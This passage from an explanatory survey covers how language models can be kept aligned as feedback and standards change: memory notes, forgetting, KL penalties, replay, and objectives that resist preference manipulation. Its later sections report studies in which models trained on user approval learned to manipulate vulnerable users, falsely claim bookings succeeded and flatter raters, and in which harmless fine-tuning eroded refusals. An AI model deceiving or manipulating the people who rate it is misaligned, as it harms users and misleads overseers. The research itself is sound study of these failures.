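| Original model | – | 21.7 |
| Prompt to prioritise the latest instruction | 44.1% | – |
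| Ordinary DPO | 44.6% | 52.5 |
| LongPO, a method for long texts | 57.8% | 84.3 |
| DZ-TiDPO, dynamic version | 59.0% | 25.4 |

Simply telling the model to prioritise the latest instruction made its replies worse. DZ-TiDPO won slightly more often than LongPO and damaged the model's general language ability much less. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, won 57.3% of comparisons with the dynamic version. The training happens once, so it could prepare a model for later changes without retraining it for each one.

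However, similar wording doesn't always signal a correction. If a customer asks for brief replies and later for brief replies with the order number, the method may suppress the first request when it should combine the two. Liao also observed models switching back and forth when the user's wishes were ambiguous.

### Moving lessons into the weights

Notes take up space in the prompt, and a model can use only so many at once. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, combine notes with training. The model first reviews a series of its own interactions and adds the lessons from each to a growing list. A frozen copy of the model then receives the list and acts as an instructor, while the model in training works without it. For each prompt x, the model in training writes a reply y, and training minimises

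$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot|e,x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where e is the list of lessons and y_{<t} is the part of the reply before word t. In words, at every point in its own reply, the model learns to continue as it would have done with the notes in front of it. It needs no ratings or reward model. The developer then deploys the new version, which gathers new lessons for the next round.

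The tests used two simple puzzle games whose rules the models had to discover. In Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 7.3% of the time without notes, 23.8% with its own notes in the prompt, and 31.1% after training on them. Training on notes from a larger model raised success to only 22.7%, although the banking agents had benefited from exchanging notes. In the other game, Sokoban, another model's success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.4% after training on lessons, but only to 7.8% after training on raw records of play. A model trained on its own replies also kept more of its ability to follow general instructions than one trained on replies written with the notes.

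The rules of the games never changed. Moving a standard that may change into the weights removes the main advantage of notes, because deleting an entry no longer deletes the lesson. The shop should therefore keep the returns period in a document and train the model only on lessons that have long stayed valid, such as checking the order number before promising a refund. If one of those lessons becomes outdated, the shop could correct the list and repeat the training without new labels, though Dong and colleagues did not test this.

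### How stored standards fail

| Failure | How it shows | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entries contradict each other | Customers get different answers to the same question in different words | Replace the old entry instead of adding another |
| The assistant retrieves an outdated entry | Wrong answers match a rule that used to be correct | Log the entries behind each reply and give entries a review date |
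| Nobody can put the standard into words | Reviewers agree with each other but not with a model that has their written criteria | Supply labelled examples or train on them |
| The store turns wrong feedback into a rule | The same error starts on one day and recurs in similar cases | Find the entry and delete it |

Safeguards designed for a fixed standard can make contradictions and outdated entries worse when the standard changes. In the banking study, the agent's instructions forbade it to contradict or weaken a verified rule, except when merging rules for nearly identical situations. If the bank had changed its policy, this restriction would have protected rules that were no longer correct. The instructions also gave the policy documents priority over the notes, but that would help only if the agent found the new document and noticed the conflict.

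When a standard is hard to put into words, examples can replace rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that keeps all its models fixed and adapts to new policies by updating a library of past cases. The shop could likewise store pairs of good and bad apologies instead of defining what makes an apology sound sincere. When customers' taste changes, the shop would have to replace the examples, which would again require some new labels, though probably far fewer than retraining would.

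Wrong feedback can do more harm in a store of rules than in training data. With a step size of 0.01, one mistaken label moves the shop's running estimate by at most 0.01, and later labels correct it. A mistaken rule can affect every matching reply until someone removes it. If 5% of corrections are wrong, a store of 400 rules contains about 20 bad ones. If the shop stores a rule only when two reviewers independently give the same correction, at most 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.95²), or about 0.3%, of the stored rules will be wrong, assuming the reviewers' errors are independent and correct answers always match. The second review delays each new rule, so the shop might skip it for changes that come from an official document, such as the new returns period.

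## Protecting what should not change

The shop's customers rate how the assistant answers delivery questions. They don't rate whether it refuses to give out another customer's address, but training on their ratings changes the same weights that make it refuse. A system trained on new feedback can therefore lose skills and safeguards that nobody rated.

Before choosing a protection, the shop has to decide which parts of the standard may change. Length and tone can change with the ratings. The returns period can change only when the shop changes its policy. The refusal to reveal addresses should stay even if customers complain. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan lists what to keep constant as one of the field's open challenges.

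### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they learn something new. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as

$$F(\pi) = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi),$$

where C is a model's average score, from 0 to 1, on general tests unrelated to the preferences it is learning. A positive F means that training has made the model less capable. The average can hide a serious loss, since a fall from 100% to 50% on one of 20 tests adds only 0.025 to F.

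New training doesn't always cause forgetting. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on one objective and then on another. They measured the share of test pairs on which the model favoured the better reply more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

| First objective, then second (dataset) | First objective: after stage 1 → after stage 2 | Second objective: after stage 1 → after stage 2 |
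|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% → 55.4% | 41.1% → 59.7% |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% → 61.4% | 38.1% → 57.8% |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 95.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% → 95.9% | 51.4% → 58.7% |
| Following instructions, then honesty (UltraFeedback) | 85.1% → 87.8% | 84.3% → 86.0% |

On HH-RLHF, training on either helpfulness or harmlessness alone made the model worse than the original on the other. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safety labels gave a much stronger signal, the model retained its harmlessness through later training. Honesty and instruction-following improved together.

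The second stage of training did not seem to directly oppose the first. The gradients for the two objectives were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, so the forgetting looks more like a side effect. Bhandari and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they measured only the small set of added weights that they trained. A developer therefore can't rule out forgetting by checking that the new labels don't contradict the old ones.

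### Losing safeguards through harmless training

Safety behaviour can weaken even when the new data contains nothing harmful. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines as the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe reply.

The largest recent figure comes from models that process speech and other sounds. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised attack success from single digits to as much as 87.12% in tests of three models and four harmless datasets. This is a worst case, because the researchers used a proximity filter to select the training data. After training, the models could still detect harmful requests but no longer reliably refused them.

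Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks has a similar effect on text models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced their safety, though less than training on harmful data did. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also used GSM8K and found that safety and helpfulness both fell as the model moved further from its starting point, though larger models lost less.

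Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* lists earlier explanations, including a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings and the shape of the loss. It instead proposes that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that directs harmful requests to a refusal.

These results come from training on fixed example answers, and training on feedback may do less damage. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that a model's KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. Reinforcement learning on the model's own replies reached the same accuracy with a smaller divergence than two methods that used fixed data. One of those methods, SimPO, learns from preference pairs, which include bad examples, so the benefit came from using the model's own replies rather than from having bad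 examples to avoid. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but showed in a simplified model that it can cause more forgetting if the initial policy has only one peak. If the shop trains with DPO on stored pairs, it may not get this advantage.

### A penalty for moving away

The reference-policy penalty is the most common protection. In round t, the learner maximises

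$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_t,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_t(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

where 𝒟_t contains the current prompts and 𝒫 the prompts on which the penalty applies. In ordinary RLHF, these are the same prompts, which leaves rare safeguards almost unprotected.

Suppose one customer in 1,000 asks for someone else's address, and the old assistant refuses 99.9% of the time. If a new version always complies, its KL divergence from the old one on those prompts is about log 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but the average over all prompts is only 0.007 nats. The shop should therefore write a few hundred prompts that test its safeguards and penalize divergence on them separately.

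The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of prompts. Suppose each round may move the learner 0.1 nats from the previous version. In a Gaussian model with a fixed standard deviation σ, shifting the mean by d gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Limiting the divergence in each round does not limit the total divergence over many rounds. A divergence of 0.1 nats allows a shift of about 0.45σ, so ten equal shifts in the same direction add up to about 4.5σ. Because divergence grows with the square of the shift, the total is 0.4 nats after two rounds, 2.5 after five and 10 after ten. At 0.1 nats, a typical reply from the new version is about 1.1 times as likely under that version as under the original, and at 10 nats it is about 22,000 times as likely.

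If the ten moves had been perpendicular to each other, their squares would have added up to 1 nat. A steady trend in the feedback, which the shop expects when its customers' tastes change, produces the larger total.

Using the original model as the reference limits the total change, but it also blocks legitimate change. In the earlier example, a fixed reference held thorough replies at about 4% of the output, while a moving one let them reach 72% by the fourth round. The shop can use the previous version as the reference for delivery questions and the original for the prompts that test safeguards. Whichever it trains against, it should also measure the distance from the original, as Bhandari and colleagues did when they trained the second stage against the first but scored both against the original model.

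### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes some old examples into each round of training. If ℓ is the training loss, the learner minimises

$$\ell(\theta;\mathcal{D}_t)+\lambda\,\ell(\theta;\mathcal{R}),$$

where ℛ is a stored sample of old preference pairs and λ sets their weight. A penalty keeps the learner close to whatever the reference policy did, including its mistakes, whereas replay protects only the behaviour in the stored pairs.

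The shop has to choose pairs whose labels are still correct for this sample, such as those about refusing to reveal addresses, and leave out those that reward a 30-day returns period. If the shop discounts old feedback, it should exempt the protected pairs so that they keep their weight.

### CPPO and COPR

Two methods from 2023 and 2024 adapt these protections to a series of preference tasks. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, start from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and add a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. They then give each reply x separate weights for learning, α(x), and retention, β(x):

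$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha(x)\,L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(x)-\beta(x)\big(\log\pi_\theta(x)-\log\pi_{t-1}(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

leaving out a term for PPO's value estimates. Likely replies with a high reward get more of both weights. If a reply is likely but poorly rewarded, or unlikely but well rewarded, learning gets more weight and retention less. Replies that are both unlikely and poorly rewarded count for less in both terms, since they may be noise.

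In the CPPO experiments, a small GPT-2 model learned to summarize Reddit posts, first about relationships and then about 28 other subjects. A larger reward model, trained on preferences from both sets of posts, scored its summaries. The experiments also used ROUGE, which measures overlap with summaries written by people.

| Method | Final preference score | Score lost on the first part | Final ROUGE |
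|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on one part, then the other | 2.50 | 0.144 | 0.186 |
| Retraining on both parts | 2.67 | 0.061 | 0.200 |
| HN-PPO, the best of the other continual methods | 2.85 | 0.028 | 0.201 |
| CPPO with learned weights | 3.21 | −0.161 | 0.179 |

The negative loss means that CPPO's summaries of relationship posts improved while it trained on other subjects. ROUGE did not improve, but people rated CPPO's summaries higher than PPO's on 100 posts (4.73 against 4.37, p = 0.037). However, the task was always to summarise a post, and the derivation assumes that the new reward model scores old prompts about the same as the old one did. CPPO therefore protects standards that still apply, but it cannot detect when a standard is out of date.

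COPR first appeared in a 2023 preprint, *COPR* (2023). Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, give the final version. For each task, the method calculates how an ideal policy would divide probability among the ranked replies to a prompt, P*. It stores these targets for a sample of prompts and minimises the error on the new task subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{R}_i}\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}^x|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^x}\big(\log P_\theta(y|\mathcal{Y}^x)-\log P_i^*(y|\mathcal{Y}^x)\big)^2\right]\le d_i$$

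for every earlier task i. Here 𝒴ˣ is the set of ranked replies, and d_i is the error on task i when the new round began. The weight on each constraint rises while the learner violates it and falls once it complies.

The tasks were answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and completing film reviews positively, all with Llama-7B. Backward transfer is how much the score on each earlier task changes, on average, from the end of training on that task to the end of the whole series, so negative values mean forgetting.

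| Method | Average final score (0 to 1) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on each task in turn | 0.720 | −0.043 |
| CPPO | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Retraining on all data | 0.786 | – |

Replacing COPR's constraints with plain replay lowered its score to 0.752, and removing them lowered it to 0.712. Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO overfits replayed pairs because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens. Consistent with this, DPO with replay produced much less varied text than COPR. On a second benchmark, with 18 subject areas in three groups, CPPO scored 0.890, retraining 0.879 and COPR 0.877. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

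COPR scored about 0.02 higher than DPO with replay on each of the two benchmarks. CPPO scored lower than DPO with replay on the first benchmark and higher on the second. It did worse than plain replay in a later comparison that did not include COPR. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on six tasks in turn, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The scores average two measures of word overlap and a language model's judgments.

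| Method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Training on each task in turn | −13.4 | 22.3 |
| O-LoRA, non-overlapping adapters | −10.5 | 23.5 |
| CPPO, reimplemented | −8.4 | 25.9 |
| Plain replay | −4.5 | 32.2 |
| L2P, separate learned prompts | +1.9 | 18.8 |
| LifeAlign | +0.9 | 37.7 |
| All six tasks at once | – | 38.0 |

LifeAlign combines replay with a loss that gives little weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. It also removes noise from each weight update and halves the part that overlaps with earlier updates. The CPPO result comes from a competing team's implementation and may understate the method's performance. L2P forgot nothing on average, but it also learned the least and had the lowest final score, so low forgetting alone does not show that a method works well.

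### Separate adapters and fixed rules

An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay frozen. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes isolating changes this way as an alternative to constraining the whole policy. The main advantage is that the developer can remove a bad adapter and restore the previous model exactly.

Freezing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that its behaviour stays the same, however. The models in *RefusalGuard* became less safe when trained with adapters, and Bhandari and colleagues changed earlier preferences by training only about 1% of the parameters. An adapter leaves other behaviour unchanged only while it is switched off. The shop could use its delivery adapter just for delivery questions, but someone may ask for an address in the middle of one, while the adapter is on.

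Rules outside the learned reward give firmer protection. If the shop's software blocks any refund above £100 until an employee approves it, training cannot remove the limit. The same software can withhold other customers' records from the assistant, so it cannot reveal their addresses.

Some rules, such as a ban on abusive replies, take judgement to enforce. For these, Chan suggests classifiers that run during deployment, including probes that read a model's internal activations and use a fraction of the compute of a language-model classifier. She adds that nobody has yet applied them to continual learning and that they are probably not sufficient alone. Training can change the activations, so the shop would also have to recheck a probe after every update.

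### Telling forgetting from an outdated standard

Strong protection can keep a model following an outdated standard, and the model will still score well on a test with old labels. Suppose the shop has 200 test cases from January. Its reviewers relabel them in June and still prefer the old behaviour in 160 cases, but want something different in the other 40. The shop trains two versions of the model on the same new feedback, one with a strong penalty and the other with a weak penalty.

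| | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old behaviour where reviewers still want it | 152 of 160 | 136 of 160 |
| Adopts the new behaviour where reviewers now want it | 10 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Agreement with the January labels | 91% | 71% |
| Agreement with the June labels | 81% | 85% |

The version with the weak penalty disagrees with the January labels on 58 cases, of which 34 are changes that the reviewers want and 24 are forgetting. Scoring against the January labels alone would count all 58 as forgetting. The version with the strong penalty forgot only 8 cases but kept the outdated behaviour in 30. To tell forgetting from outdated behaviour, a tester has to get current labels for the old cases and score those whose labels changed separately from those whose labels did not.

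Weakening the penalty raised adoption from 10 of the 40 changes to 34, so the penalty was the obstacle. If both versions had missed most of the changes, the problem might instead have been that the new labels were too few or too noisy.

The shop's written rules define correct behavior for safeguards, and new ratings don't change those rules. If one of the 24 forgotten cases is a refusal to reveal an address, the shop should reject that version despite its higher overall agreement. When a safeguard becomes outdated, for example because the law changes, someone with authority over the rule should change it and update the test cases.

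Some tests stay valid when the correct answers change. Chan recommends checking invariances. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, whatever the laws currently are. Likewise, the assistant should state the same returns period to two customers whose questions are identical except for the customer's name. Such a test can reveal damage without new labels, but an assistant that consistently gives an outdated answer will pass it.

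## Stopping the learner from shaping the feedback it receives

A learner can get better ratings by serving people's wishes well or by changing those wishes to make them easier to serve. If changing them takes less effort, training can reward it. This can happen without the learner planning it. If certain replies make people easier to please, later ratings rise, and training that credits those replies for the higher ratings makes them more common.

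Suppose the shop's customers want a delivery date when a parcel is late, and the assistant can find one only by querying the courier. If warm apologies gradually lead customers to expect nothing more, the assistant can satisfy them without finding the date. Discounting old labels and retraining often would then make matters worse, because the assistant would stop giving dates as soon as customers stopped expecting them. Performative prediction describes where retraining converges when people react to a model, but a developer also needs to know which objectives reward the learner for causing those reactions.

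### When actions can change the reward function

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states as it acts and collects rewards from one fixed function. Their dynamic-reward version (DR-MDP) adds θ, which here stands for the person's cognitive state: whatever affects how she judges an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. After action a in state s, the next state and the next θ follow the probabilities

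$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

The reward R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) depends on θ, so a person can judge the same action differently as θ changes. The system's action a_t helps determine θ_{t+1}, so it can change how the person judges the system's later actions.

For example, a customer values replies of type A at 1 a step and replies of type B at nothing. The assistant can spend one step on persuasion, which is worth nothing in itself but makes her value B at 3 a step and A at nothing. The assistant then has ten steps to use:

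| Who scores each step | Persuade once, then give B nine times | Give A ten times |
|---|---|---|
| The customer as she is at that step | 27 | 10 |
| The customer as she was at the start | 0 | 10 |

If each step is scored by her wishes at that step, persuasion scores higher over n steps when 3(n − 1) > n, so from two steps onwards. If she came to value B at only 1.2, persuasion would still score higher from seven steps onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it by a fixed margin, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough.

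They define a policy as influencing a person if her cognitive states follow a different probability distribution than they would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect.

### Eight objectives

The formal model doesn't specify which version of the customer should score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The third column of the table applies each one to the example, assuming the customer would have kept valuing A if the assistant had left her alone.

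| Objective | Who scores each step | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Persuades | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Persuades | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Gives A | Holds people to wishes they may outgrow |
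| Natural-shift reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives A | Cannot aim for anything better than that natural change |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with influence forbidden | Gives A | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later steps | Gives A | Permits influence that pays at once |
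| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may end up worse off than under inaction | Doesn't persuade | Inaction may be the only choice left |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, since people judge a reply after reading it. Final reward is more permissive. In the example, the assistant could give the customer nine replies of type B that she doesn't want, persuade her in the last step and still score 27.

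Initial reward prevents persuasion in the example but fails in others. In one of Carroll and colleagues' cases, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already is one when the developer learns his wishes, the policy that maximises initial reward keeps him that way, and even restores his belief if he happens to lose it. Refitting the reward model wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob would ask for more of the same. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. Maximising his initial reward means urging him to become one, so the objective can also push people away from the wishes it starts from. Natural-shift reward has the same fault here, because he would have kept his ambition without the system.

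Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence, so in most of the paper's examples the only optimal policy is to do nothing. Myopic reward fails on clickbait because clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

ParetoUD has two parts. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if, for every θ that the person could reach,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

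Among these policies, the developer picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. If inaction leaves the customer with nothing, persuasion is one of these policies, since it gives her original self 0 and her persuaded self 27. But it isn't Pareto efficient, because ten replies of type B without persuasion would give 0 and 30. ParetoUD provides no way to choose between ten replies of type A and ten of type B, each of which suits one version of her. If she could get A without the assistant, only ten replies of type A would satisfy ParetoUD.

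Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to cause unwanted influence or are too risk-averse. Their examples prove that none of the eight is right in every setting, but not that each would fail in a given product. The examples have only a few states, with rewards chosen to expose a weakness, so they can't show how often that weakness would matter. The conclusion fits privileged reward least well, because Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with it if the chosen version leads to good behaviour, so the difficulty is choosing the right version.

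They also acknowledge that the same numbers could describe influence that seems desirable. If Bob's two states were "can't read" and "can read", few people would object to the change. The mathematics alone therefore can't identify unwanted influence. The shop could decide that it's acceptable to help customers understand the returns form but not to lower their expectations, then choose an objective for each kind of question.

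### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Instead of choosing whose wishes count, a developer can restrict how the system learns what people want. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. Let R̄(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history h_m,

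$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\,\bar R(h)\quad\text{is the same for every policy }\pi.$$

The agent's choices can affect what it finds out, but they cannot move the expected result towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This requires a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ. The agent's experience may then only help it work out which environment it is in:

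$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

In their example, a child will become either a banker (reward 10) or a doctor (reward 1), depending on what the first parent she asks recommends. If her parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals a fact that she can't change. If each parent is independently equally likely to recommend either career, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, because her choice of parent can change the answer but not the odds. If she knows that her mother will recommend banking and her father medicine, the process is riggable, because she can choose her career by choosing which parent to ask.

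An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Both reward functions remain equally likely, as the definition requires, but the agent does best by swapping them and losing on purpose.

Riggable processes can make an agent accept a loss under every reward function it considers. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid where each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the riggable agent avoided them and collected the banker's money. Its objective gave both careers equal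 weight if it hadn't asked, so it valued this at 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable process became a doctor and earned 0.9. Composer's invalid commands at Cursor had a similar effect, since they kept its likely failures out of the reward.

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by setting its target to what people would have said under a fixed default policy. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope in an hour, so it can write its own. If the target is what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope does not change the target.

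To apply this, a developer must specify the default policy, estimate what would have happened under it, and define exactly what counts as a person's answer. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a serious obstacle for a system meant to follow changing feedback, because the developer must decide in advance which later changes will count.

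The shop can use the 5% of customers who stay on the January version to approximate the default. If their judgements set the standard, the new assistant can't change it through what it tells its own customers, unless the two groups talk to each other. But when the 5% judge a new reply, that reply can still flatter or mislead them.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to exploit the people who rate them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, on approval from users that other language models simulated. In each round, they collected conversations with the current version and trained it with KTO, a method that learns from single thumbs up or down instead of preference pairs. The starting prompts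 covered four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Help with bookings | Not mentioning an error that the user couldn't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
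| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds when every simulated user rewarded them, and similar ones appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so in the therapy setting the researchers also reduced the share of users who could be manipulated. Background texts described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent.

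Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group while giving everyone else suitable advice. This happened even when the text didn't call those users gullible. A developer who looked at average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss such behaviour, since 98% of users would see nothing wrong.

The researchers tried two safeguards. One mixed standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity. Those tests had detected little to begin with, since the model trained with 2% of users open to manipulation scored about the same on them as the original model.

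The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to check conversations before training. The researchers gave it a general instruction, a set of principles or a five-point scale for harm, and in another version they trained against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy-style and political settings, it removed much of the problematic data, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini detected this less reliably than lies.

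The experiments show that models can learn to find and exploit weak raters, but not how common such raters are, because the simulated users followed instructions about what to reward. Williams and colleagues also call the setting with risky choices unrealistic. The problem isn't limited to simulations, however. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

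### What real users reward

Later studies with real users support parts of this picture. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a Llama 3 model partly on the heart reactions that people gave Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on the heart reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

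The replies became more positive and bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, the model learned to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Scores for helpfulness and safety both fell, although the introduction reports that training maintained both. Helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The heart reward also sometimes penalised proper refusals.

Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. A small group of users can therefore change the tone for everybody. The test measured only how people reacted, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot changed what they want. User approval was also a poor guide for an overly flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

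Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for more serious effects. They looked for replies that could distort a user's view of reality, make value judgements for her or take over decisions that should reflect her values. The most common severe form, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline.

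This pattern would lead training on thumbs-up ratings in a harmful direction. But the people who leave ratings are not a random sample, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did next. They also found cases of actual harm, including users who sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it. They acknowledge that the ratings could instead reflect a lasting wish to defer to an adviser.

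Language models can also change people's preferences when instructed to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports how often people reversed their position after talking to a model instructed to manipulate them. The effect ratios, where 1 means no effect, were 2.10 for public policy, 3.44 for finance and 1.42 for health. Effects on what people did with their money were smaller, and only the one for finance (1.52) was clearly above 1. These results show that models can change minds when told to, while Williams and colleagues' simulations show how training on approval could lead models to use that ability.

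### Estimating and penalising shifts

Before releasing a new version, a developer could try to predict how it will change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this for systems that recommend content. The method trains a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences from her history, and an assumed rule for how people choose is used to predict her choice from those preferences. Repeating these two steps with a new recommender simulates how her preferences would develop under it.

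They then add two terms to the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,r_t(u_t^{\text{natural}})\Big].$$

Each r_t is the value of the item the user chose at step t. To calculate this value, the first term uses her current preferences u_t, the second uses her initial ones, and the third uses those she would have developed with random recommendations. The ν weights set the importance of the added terms. A recommender that changes what a user wants scores well only on the first term.

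In the main test, the researchers trained recommenders directly on simulated users and measured their true preferences:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
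| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender gained the most engagement by shifting users toward preferences that made them more predictable. Judged by the users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company might be unwilling to accept it. The penalised recommenders' higher sums are also less impressive than they look, because those recommenders were trained on exactly that sum.

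A more realistic test used the learned model of users for both training and evaluation. It ranked the recommenders correctly, but its estimated sum for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender was 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36.

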